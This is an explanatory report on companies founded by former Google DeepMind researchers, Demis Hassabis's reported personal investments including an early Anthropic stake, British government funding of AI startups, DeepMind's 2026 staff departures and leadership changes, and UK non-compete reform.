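# Startups Founded by Former DeepMind Staff and Demis Hassabis's Investments in Them

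## What the Financial Times reported in May 2026

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It began as DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Since 2021, former DeepMind researchers have founded companies, and investors have put billions of dollars into those companies. Hassabis has invested his own money in some of them and in one of Google's competitors.

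Much of the public information about these startups and Hassabis's investments in them comes from one Financial Times article, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*, published on 19 May 2026. It reported that former DeepMind researchers had founded more than a dozen companies since 2021 and raised at least $14 billion. It also reported that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes directly with Google.

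### DeepMind up to 2023

In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled launching DeepMind in 2010, when many people thought of general AI as science fiction. At the time of the sale, however, The Guardian called it a two-year-old start-up in *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014). Its public results then amounted to programs that could play computer games, though its stated aim was to build computers that think like humans.

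Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind. It confirmed the purchase but not the price, so every published figure comes from press reports. The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian first printed $400 million (about £242 million), then corrected it the same day to £400 million ($650 million). Reports still confuse pounds and dollars: the Financial Times gave £400 million in 2026, but Jones's summary of the same article for the business site Sherwood News, *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder*, gave about $400 million.

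On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team within Google, and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit. The Financial Times described the merger as a response to OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had set off the AI boom. Hassabis remained chief executive until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), so he was still running Google's AI laboratory when the news of his Anthropic investment came out.

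### How a young company raises money

An angel investor is a person who puts their own money into a young company, usually in return for a small share of it. Angels tend to invest early, when a company may have little besides its founders. They often cannot sell their shares for years, because shares in a private company are not traded on an open market.

Larger sums usually come from venture capital firms, which invest other people's money. The company raises these sums in rounds, selling new shares at an agreed price in each one. The seed round normally comes first, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. These labels indicate order, not size. Anthropic (2021) raised $124 million in its Series A. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, raised almost nine times as much in its seed round. Silver used to lead DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, a kind of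 training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

A round also sets the company's valuation, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, not the money the company has in the bank. The law firm Cooley, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), gave Ineffable's valuation as $5.1 billion "post-money", which includes the $1.1 billion that investors had just paid in. The "pre-money" valuation, which excludes that investment, was $4.0 billion. The company had existed only since November 2025, according to the registry records that Fortune (2026) consulted.

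If all the cash bought new shares, the investors in that round received 1.1/5.1 of Ineffable, or about 22%. Existing shareholders then owned a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. A 1% holding before the round would have become about 0.78% after it. Its value would have stayed the same, since 1% of $4.0 billion and 0.78% of $5.1 billion are both roughly $40 million. But because of dilution, an angel's original percentage is a poor guide to what the angel owns several rounds later.

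### The claims and the evidence for them

The Anthropic stake is the article's main news, and the public evidence for it is thin. The Financial Times attributed it to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". It cited no document and quoted neither Hassabis nor Anthropic about it. The only company statement in the article, apparently from Google, praises DeepMind alumni in general and does not mention Anthropic.

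Other outlets repeated the story the same day without adding evidence. Semafor and Jones relied on the Financial Times, while MT Newswires, in *Market Chatter* (2026), asked Anthropic for comment and got no answer. The claim is probably true, because it is specific, the two prominent companies involved could easily have contradicted it, and none of this coverage carried a denial. However, it still rests on the word of one newspaper's unnamed sources.

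Google has openly invested billions of dollars in Anthropic as part of a partnership that also covers cloud computing. The Financial Times reported in May that Hassabis also had a personal financial interest in Anthropic, separate from Google's.

The Financial Times cited PitchBook and Dealroom, two commercial databases of private companies and their funding, for the count of companies and the $14 billion. This is better evidence than an anonymous source, but readers cannot check the figures from the article because it does not give the full list of companies, the amount for each or the rule for including them. The total covers companies founded by former DeepMind "researchers", but a later passage lists start-ups founded by former "employees", a wider group.

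The Financial Times names eight companies in that passage: AMI Labs, Cursive AI, Harvey, Latent Apps, Mistral, Orbital Materials, Recursive Superintelligence and Reflection AI. Elsewhere in the article it mentions Ineffable, Inflection AI and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. Tantum Collins, a former DeepMind researcher and White House official, was starting another company with two former colleagues, but it had no public name yet. That makes twelve, so "more than a dozen" must include at least one company that the newspaper either left out or mentioned for some other reason. Cusp.ai, a Cambridge company that searches for new materials, may be one such company. A person close to it told the Financial Times that about a third of its employees, not counting the founders, had come from DeepMind or Isomorphic.

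Isomorphic differs from the rest of the group because it is a spin-out, which Hassabis founded while he was running DeepMind. Bloomberg, in *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), described it as a company formed out of DeepMind in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold, the laboratory's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Including it makes the $14 billion a poor measure of what people raised after leaving DeepMind.

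The article also names three other investments by Hassabis:

- Inflection AI, which Suleyman launched before he joined Microsoft in 2024
- Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company
- Entrepreneurs First, an organisation that helps people start companies

The Financial Times stated all three as fact and gave no source for any. The public record neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about Ineffable. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that put $20 million into Ineffable's seed round, named ten other investors. Its list included Google but not Hassabis, and the bank did not present it as complete.

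The claims about Hassabis's influence come mostly from people who know him or worked for him. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneurs First, credited him with "a huge amount of soft power at Google and beyond" and said that the capital available to his protégés was a big driver of the new companies. The newspaper disclosed that Clifford is a long-time associate of Hassabis and that Hassabis has invested in Entrepreneurs First. Collins said that DeepMind had provided an early template for turning frontier research into viable businesses. Two promotions were more concrete evidence of influence inside Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became Google's chief AI architect in 2025, and Pushmeet Kohli, who had led research including AlphaFold, became chief scientist at Google Cloud in April 2026.

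### Two common misreadings

The Financial Times wrote on 19 May that Isomorphic and Ineffable had together raised more than $3 billion "in the past month". Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion on 27 April, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $2.1 billion Series B on 12 May. Bloomberg had reported on 8 May, in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026), that Isomorphic's round was still open. About two-thirds of the combined $3.2 billion was therefore raised in May rather than April.

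Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, not DeepMind. According to AI Business, in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Readers could easily mistake Anthropic for a DeepMind alumni company because the headline about Hassabis and Anthropic stands directly above a line about his protégés raising billions. People close to Anthropic told the newspaper that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model.

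The distinction greatly affects the totals. Soon after the article appeared, Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That is more than four times the $14 billion attributed to all the alumni companies combined.

### What the article leaves out

The Financial Times did not report how much Hassabis invested in any of these companies, when he invested or on what terms. It also did not establish whether he still holds the Anthropic shares.

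The amount could make the Anthropic stake either trivial or enormous. The newspaper gave Anthropic's valuation as $900 billion, and at that price one thousandth of one per cent of the company would be worth $9 million, while a tenth of one per cent would be worth $900 million. (The Next Web's later figure of $965 billion is higher by exactly the $65 billion that Anthropic raised, so the two are probably the same valuation before and after the new cash.)

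The date matters more for judging whether the investment was proper. In 2021 Anthropic was a small research company that had announced plans to build prototypes, and an investment by Hassabis then would have been a bet on a fellow researcher. If he invested after ChatGPT's release and the 2023 merger, he was buying a stake in a direct commercial competitor while running Google's own AI effort. The word "early" suggests that he invested around 2021 but doesn't prove it.

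Published lists of Anthropic's first investors do not show whether Hassabis was one of them. FinSMEs (2021), a funding news site, reported that Jaan Tallinn led the Series A and listed four other backers "and others", who could include Hassabis. Anthropic did not name him among its Series B investors either, but companies often leave small shareholders out of such announcements.

A small shareholder normally has no say in how a company is run, though some investors negotiate a right to see its accounts or attend board meetings. The Financial Times did not report that Hassabis had any such rights. It also did not report whether Google knew of or approved the investment, which would be directly relevant to any conflict of interest.

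A stock market listing may not fill these gaps. Anthropic filed publicly for a share sale on 26 October and plans to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). US rules require a prospectus to show the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. An angel investor with a much smaller stake does not have to be listed unless he sells shares in the offering.

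Because so much information is missing, people can interpret the same facts in at least four ways. One view is that the new companies benefit Britain, where several have settled, and extend DeepMind's influence well beyond Google. Another is that Google DeepMind is weaker because its best researchers are leaving to work for competitors. Critics of concentrated power see the investments as a sign that leaders of supposedly rival AI companies are too closely tied to one another. Sceptics about the valuations think investors are paying for the founders' reputations, long before most of these companies have results to sell.

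## The view that the new companies are a gain for Britain and for DeepMind's influence

People who welcome the new companies usually point out that DeepMind stayed in London after Google bought it. *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter article from July 2026, noted that many people credit London's thriving AI scene to Hassabis's resistance to moving the company to America. Researchers came to London to work at DeepMind, and some who left started companies there. On this view, Britain lost control of DeepMind in 2014 but gained many other companies, and DeepMind's influence grew as its former staff took its methods elsewhere.

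When Matt Clifford made this case to the Financial Times, he talked mainly about Hassabis. Hassabis "was a pioneer before it was obvious what AI was", Clifford said, and investors are now eager to fund his protégés. This helps explain the "soft power" that Clifford sees in him, because Hassabis's good opinion can presumably help a founder raise money even when Hassabis has no formal role in the company. Clifford also said that "despite having stayed in London, Demis's influence only increased".

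Tantum Collins called DeepMind "a proof point and a source of inspiration" for the AI companies around King's Cross in north London. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell when Google bought it, so later founders could point to it when they asked investors to pay for years of research. Collins also credited Hassabis with a disciplined way of choosing research and business priorities. Google said in a statement that DeepMind experience was "a hallmark of deep expertise and high quality work".

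Jacob Houlberg, who co-founded Evertrace, a data company that tracks new founders, said in Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* that DeepMind was doing for AI what Klarna and Spotify had done for European technology. Former employees of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Spotify, a Swedish music-streaming company, went on to start many other companies. Houlberg also told Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, that very few companies of DeepMind's size had produced so many influential AI start-ups.

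All of them stand to gain if people think highly of DeepMind. Hassabis has invested in Clifford's Entrepreneurs First, and Collins is starting a company of his own. Google or its parent, Alphabet, owns shares in both Isomorphic and Ineffable, and Evertrace sells its data to venture capital firms. They also know the new companies better than most outsiders do. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of how those companies are formed, but weaker evidence of how much Britain gains from them.

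### How the cluster is supposed to work

A cluster is a group of companies in the same industry that benefit from being close together. The most obvious benefit is trained staff. A new company near DeepMind can hire people who already know how to run large AI experiments, and those people can change jobs without moving house. Joining a start-up is also less risky for them, because there are other employers nearby if it fails. Cusp.ai drew many of its staff from DeepMind and Isomorphic, and Wojciech Czarnecki, a senior DeepMind researcher, joined Ineffable as its chief scientific officer.

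Former colleagues also know whom to trust. Collins found both of his co-founders among former DeepMind researchers. Investors benefit from the same contacts, since a firm that has studied one alumni company knows people who can vouch for the next founder. Some have invested repeatedly. Thrive Capital, an American venture firm, led Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round in May 2026 after leading its $600 million round with Google's venture arm, GV, a year earlier, according to *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026). GV also led a $500 million round for Recursive Superintelligence, which Chandler described as a London start-up. Its senior people include the former DeepMind scientist Tim Rocktäschel.

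Much of this activity takes place around King's Cross station. University College London (UCL), where Hassabis took his doctorate and David Silver is a professor, is a short walk away, and trains run directly to Cambridge. The Financial Times' *King's Cross is the Silicon Roundabout of AI* compared UCL's role to Stanford's in Silicon Valley. James Lo, who founded Ethos AI with the former DeepMind scientist Daniel Mankowitz, explained in *The new Square Mile* why he chose the area: "All the talent is here – DeepMind, Meta, everybody's here." An office broker said in the same article that Shoreditch, London's earlier start-up district, now takes the overflow from King's Cross, whereas it used to be the other way round.

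DeepMind did not create the district, however. Google acquired its site there in 2013, a year before it bought DeepMind, and redevelopment had already begun. It accelerated after the Eurostar terminus moved to St Pancras, next door, in 2007, and developers then spent about £3 billion on the area. DeepMind's presence is a good explanation of why AI companies in particular now want to be there, but the railway and the planners also helped create the district.

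A cluster also has disadvantages for its smaller companies, because richer ones can hire from the same pool of staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding in King's Cross. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* reported that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. The Financial Times column called this the "Wimbledon effect", after the tennis tournament that Britain hosts and foreigners usually win. Britain itself produces few leading models. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by the start-up news site 150sec, counted one notable British model in the previous year, against 50 American and 30 Chinese.

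### What the British government has contributed

The government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*. The fund, which is smaller than Ineffable's seed round, buys shares in young British AI companies, usually for £1 million to £10 million each. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs it, also offers fast-track visas for a company's recruits and up to a million hours of computing on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argued that British companies had too often had to raise money abroad. The unit planned to concentrate its resources where Britain could win, because it could not outspend larger economies.

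Ineffable was the fund's second direct investment. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* announced it on 27 April but gave no amount, calling such figures commercially sensitive. Isomorphic became the third on 12 May, again for an undisclosed sum.

Cursive, which the former DeepMind scientist Olivier Hénaff co-founded, received a different kind of help. In April the government listed it among six companies that would get time on public supercomputers. Tech.eu's report that the fund had backed Cursive could give the impression that the government owned shares. Some of the six companies gave the fund a right of first refusal, a chance to invest in a later round before other investors, but the government did not say whether Cursive was one of them.

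The British Business Bank published the size of its investment in Ineffable, which was $20 million, or about 1.8% of the $1.1 billion round. The round valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion, so the bank received about 0.4% of the company if it paid the same price per share as the other investors. Even if the Sovereign AI Fund invested £10 million, the top of its usual range, the two public holdings would total less than 1%.

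A shareholder with less than 1% of the votes cannot block a sale or stop a company from moving abroad, and neither the bank nor the government announced any special rights. Ineffable also did not depend on public money to complete the round, because private investors supplied nearly all of the funding.

The bank did buy a share of any future gains. If Ineffable were worth $100 billion, the bank's shares would be worth about $390 million before any further dilution. That would be an excellent return on $20 million, but the company's taxes would probably matter more to Britain if it stayed.

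The government's supercomputers and visa support may be more useful than its cash. Sovereign AI (2026) listed Ineffable among the start-ups that can use both. A million hours of computing would be worth only $3 million at $3 an hour, which is trivial for Ineffable but could matter to a company with much less cash. Faster visas could help Ineffable more, since it competes worldwide for a small number of researchers.

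Critics have focused on who owns the companies. An article in the New Statesman reported on freedom of information requests by The New Contract, the writer's organisation. The responses indicated that American owners controlled more than a third of the companies backed through the fund, and that the government had attached no conditions to these investments. The Stack made a more specific complaint about the Isomorphic stake. Its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*, contrasted the fund's stated focus on young companies with its choice of a Google-owned laboratory that was raising $2.1 billion. Isomorphic did not need a small public investment, though the government may have wanted a connection with a large London employer.

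### How much of the benefit stays in Britain

Most of the founders in Evertrace's data are not in Britain. Evertrace counted 112 DeepMind alumni who had recently started a company or seemed to be starting one. Its count is much higher than the Financial Times's because it includes former interns and people with no public company yet. Of the 112, 70 (about 63%) were in the United States and 28 (25%) were in the United Kingdom. Chandler's headline figure of 33% also includes nine founders in other European countries.

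These figures do not show that 70 people left Britain. Google DeepMind has had many American staff since 2023, when it absorbed Google Brain, whose main base was in California. Some of the American founders may never have worked in London. One of them, Noah Goodman, whose company is Humans&, is a Stanford professor. To measure how many founders Britain is losing, Evertrace would need to publish where each person worked before leaving DeepMind.

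Counting founders also gives a former intern's first company the same weight as Ineffable. Britain looks stronger when measured by money raised, since Ineffable and Isomorphic raised $3.2 billion between them in the spring of 2026. But Britain would lose much of this apparent gain if either company left.

Entrepreneurs First is clearer evidence that companies are moving. It recruits people before they have a business idea, helps them find co-founders and gives their companies their first money. In 2024 it began moving every company it funded to the San Francisco Bay Area before the seed round. It now describes itself as a San Francisco company, though it keeps an office in London. All its new companies incorporate in the United States, and it expects them to build their businesses from San Francisco.

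The organisation's reasons were commercial. It said that since the move its companies had, on average, raised money in half the time and at twice the valuation. The AI investment boom of the same period probably explains part of the improvement, but founders have good reason to want it whatever the cause. The policy also affects the kind of company the British government wants to support. PolyAI, a voice-assistant company, came through Entrepreneurs First and later received money from the British Business Bank. A similar company joining the programme today would be American from the start.

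Clifford told the Financial Times that Hassabis had gained influence while staying in London, yet he chairs an organisation that tells its own founders to leave Europe. Both positions can be reasonable, because Hassabis already had a large laboratory and Google's money by the time he was competing for influence inside Google, whereas a new founder still has to find investors, and most large investors are in America.

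American investors also lead most of the large rounds for companies that stay. Thrive led both of Isomorphic's, and the British Business Bank's list of investors in Ineffable begins with the Californian firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, though it also includes some European investors, such as the Swedish firm EQT. Saul Klein, co-founder of the London venture firm Phoenix Court, told the Financial Times that companies in its portfolio were about to raise $2 billion, with only about 10% coming from British investors. If those companies succeed, most of the profit on that money will go abroad even if every employee works in London.

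### The government's reply and the evidence that would settle the question

Ministers accept much of this criticism. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced an investment in the chip company Fractile in November, he said that too much of the wealth from British ideas had ended up elsewhere. He promised in the UK government's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) that the fund would bring more of the jobs and profits home. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, had a similar aim, saying in The National's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (2026) that Britain should be a technology superpower and "not a vassal state". The same article reported that the government was preparing visa changes to help American technology companies bring staff to Britain.

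The UK government has described sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control", according to the International Trade Administration, an American agency that helps exporters. On this reasoning, Britain gains bargaining power if important AI companies employ people and do research there, whoever owns the shares. *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, the UK government's announcement of the Isomorphic investment, said that every company the fund supports has a "meaningful presence" in Britain, but it set no minimum number of staff.

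Narayan offered a somewhat better test in an answer to Parliament on 22 May, saying the government would judge the fund partly by its success in "growing and anchoring" important AI companies in the UK (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Kendall (2025), writing as technology secretary to a House of Commons committee, had already proposed measures for the life sciences, which include Isomorphic. Among them were the number of companies worth more than £10 billion, the number in the FTSE 350 index of large London-listed companies and the number of stock market flotations.

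Employment is the easiest of these outcomes to check, because British companies of any size publish staff numbers in their annual accounts. If Ineffable and Isomorphic still employ most of their researchers in London in five years, the optimists will have a strong case. DeepMind was still a large London employer twelve years after Google bought it, which supports their view. Its researchers have paid tax and spent their salaries in Britain, and some have started companies there.

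Tax on profits will take longer to judge. A company that is spending its investors' money on research has no profits to tax, and when it makes them, where they are taxed will depend partly on where it holds its patents and software. Britain could therefore keep the laboratories and still miss much of the corporation tax.

A London flotation would help the city's financial firms, but it may be the least likely outcome. The law firm CMS warned that companies that grow up in Britain may still go to the United States, because London has been losing listings to American exchanges. Houlberg's examples, Spotify and Klarna, both listed in New York but kept large offices in Stockholm, so a foreign listing is a weak sign that jobs will also move abroad.

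Control matters most when a company changes its plans. A 2021 law already lets ministers review and block takeovers on national security grounds without owning shares, but it gives them no general power over where a foreign owner puts its managers. Nolan reported that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed delays to Google's models and several prominent departures. Google shifted the leadership of its AI work from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026).

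Clifford's remark that Hassabis's influence "only increased" in London was therefore out of date within three months. DeepMind kept more of its influence on Google than London did, because Kavukcuoglu had been DeepMind's chief technology officer.

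## The view that the departures weaken Google DeepMind

Researchers who leave DeepMind to start companies stop building Google's models, so the startups that benefit Britain also weaken Google to some extent. Many others leave to work for Google's competitors. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, recalled a time when DeepMind bragged that no one ever left.

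Some of DeepMind's own engineers have told reporters anonymously that they share the worry. They think DeepMind is losing unusually many good people and that this is making its models worse. There is much better evidence for the losses than for any effect on the models.

### How many people DeepMind is losing

The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Zeki shared them with Fortune, which published them on 27 August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled that month. It excluded managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing job.

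Zeki may have undercounted these staff because it relied on public information. It also has a business interest in the subject, since it advertised its dataset as a way to predict how innovative technology companies will be (Zeki Data, 2025). Google DeepMind did not respond when Fortune asked about the findings.

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki recorded across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. No other major AI laboratory's share dropped as steeply in any region. Zeki also found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate, DeepMind hired roughly 30% fewer people there at the end of the three years than at the start, so its share did not fall only because rivals were hiring more. Mistral and Anthropic gained the most from DeepMind's decline. Mistral is one of the alumni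 companies that the Financial Times named, so DeepMind now competes for European staff with a company that its own former researchers helped to start.

Worldwide, DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but by a much smaller margin than before. Zeki's figures for four of the companies were:

| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
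|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023); about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

A young company will almost always have a high ratio, because it is growing from a small base and few of its staff have been there long enough to want to leave. DeepMind's figure for 2023 may also be too high. The merger with Google Brain took place early in the quarter that Zeki used as its starting point, so Brain researchers who then changed "Google" to "Google DeepMind" on their public profiles could have been counted as new hires. Nolan did not report how Zeki treated them. At 27% growth a year, a workforce doubles in about three years, so DeepMind is not running short of people.

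Zeki reported a net loss in large language models, the technology behind Gemini, and in related systems that also handle images and sound, but this does not necessarily mean that DeepMind lost more specialists than it hired. Specialists in these fields made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners, but those are shares of different totals. At two joiners for every leaver, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals would include about 31, so DeepMind would have gained specialists. Zeki's data cannot show whether those 31 newcomers could replace 19 people who already knew how to build Gemini.

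AlphaFold2 made DeepMind famous among biologists, and 13 of the 29 authors that Zeki counted on its 2021 paper have since left. That is about 11% a year, which is probably not unusual for a technology company, but those who left include some of the people Google would least have wanted to lose. Nolan cited a July Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year to Gemini, other scientific projects and Isomorphic Labs.

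### Where the leavers go

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's study, 60% went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). The other 40% includes founders, but also everyone who joined a smaller company or a university or stopped working, so founders must be a minority of the leavers, and probably a small one.

The $14 billion raised by alumni companies is a poor guide to how much Google has lost. A start-up without a product may not compete with Gemini for years, if ever, while a researcher who joins Anthropic or OpenAI can start improving a competing model as soon as their contract allows.

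Zeki's study left out managers and executives, who may be more likely to start companies, so it could make founders look rarer than they are. The distinction between founding a company and joining one is also unclear. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that in September Silver's company, Ineffable, gave the title of co-founder to six people who had joined after it was set up. They included two DeepMind veterans, Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki. Eleven days earlier, Nolan had described Czarnecki as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental.

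### The departures of 2026

Silver left in January, after nearly 13 years. He was one of DeepMind's earliest employees and had led work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Google lost a leading scientist but kept a connection with him by later investing in Ineffable.

Two departures in June worried investors more. On 18 June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Gemini, announced he was joining OpenAI. Shazeer was a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models. Within about two days, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced he was joining Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

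Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the following Monday, according to Kahn, and by as much as 7% at one point that day, according to Albergotti's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (2026). Kahn and Albergotti both linked the fall to the two departures, but stock markets were falling around the world at about the same time, so the departures may explain only part of it.

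On 5 August Google reorganised the laboratory. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic. Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini as a senior vice-president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

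Minutes later, news broke that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company, which raised $1.2 billion, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Nolan reported that Alphabet was a founding investor and would supply the company with cloud computing. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the day's news.

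Discovery Loop is a better example of Google losing people than of London losing them. Dean helped to found Google Brain in California, and Ghemawat had spent his career on Google's computing systems. Both belonged to the part of Google DeepMind that was separate from DeepMind until 2023.

Staff in London were more concerned about the change at the top. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research. That month Google also moved a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into its global affairs department,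 according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The move makes Google's assurance about independence harder to accept in full.

### Why staff say they are leaving

Current and former staff told Fortune that Gemini had displaced the open-ended research that once attracted them. One former engineer said people who came before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also made it harder to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to stop competitors from using its results. Academics build their reputations on published work, so the rules made DeepMind less attractive to them. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

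Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as these rules tightened. But a wish for open research cannot explain most of the departures, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are also racing to build commercial models and have their own secrets to protect. It better explains the departures of people who start companies, where they can choose the research themselves. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave his team freer to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

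Pay is a more likely reason for joining a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing for initial public offerings (IPOs). An employee who receives shares before an IPO can become very rich if the price rises, whereas Google's shares already trade at a price that reflects its size. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee said. This attraction should weaken once the companies are listed, because new recruits will then receive shares at the market price.

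Google has responded with retention bonuses and with share awards that vest sooner. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money explained his move. He thought Jumper would leave only for a better scientific opportunity, which Kahn considered much worse news for Google. Neither Jumper nor Shazeer had publicly given a reason at that point.

Some engineers were also tired, or frustrated that Google was behind its competitors. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up. Two complained that they rarely saw Hassabis, while Google co-founder Sergey Brin worked closely with the Gemini team. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

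Military work led at least a few people to leave. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he fought the deal from inside the company. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which may have made it more attractive than OpenAI to people who felt as he did.

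Other objectors want to stay and change the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 staff in London will soon vote on a union, whose supporters want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

Nearly all of these explanations come from a few people who would not give their names, possibly in part because of their contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November that some British staff were protesting against a clause that bars them for life from disparaging the company. Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits but left existing contracts unchanged. Former employees therefore take less legal risk by praising DeepMind in public than by criticising it, so public accounts are probably more favourable to Google than private ones.

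### Non-compete clauses and the plan to restrict them

A non-compete clause bars people from working for a competitor for a set time after their employment ends. An employee who resigns and is put on garden leave stays on the payroll during the notice period but does no work and cannot start another job. Press accounts of DeepMind's contracts often conflate the two.

In 2025 former employees told Business Insider that people who worked on Gemini often had six-month noncompetes, and that some senior researchers had year-long ones. Some people received full pay while they waited, according to TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quoted one former employee as saying of a year's delay, "That's forever in AI." Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market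 and that it used noncompetes selectively, according to ITC.ua's *Google pays salaries to AI engineers for a year after dismissal*.

British courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest. California does not enforce them, so Google can use them to delay a researcher's move in London but not in Mountain View. Zeki may also miss some recent departures, because a person on garden leave may not update a public profile until the new job begins.

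The restrictions slow new companies as well as large rivals. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a new law. He said some companies had gone "too far" with such clauses (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*).

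Some headlines overstated the promise. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) announced a ban, but *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), a note from a barristers' chambers, pointed out that the government had given no details of what the law would do. Lobby groups for finance and consulting soon asked for reform instead of abolition (Ingham, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, 2026). In May 2023 the Conservative government had said it would limit non-competes to three months, but it had not done so when it lost power in 2024 (Lewis Silkin, *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, 2025).

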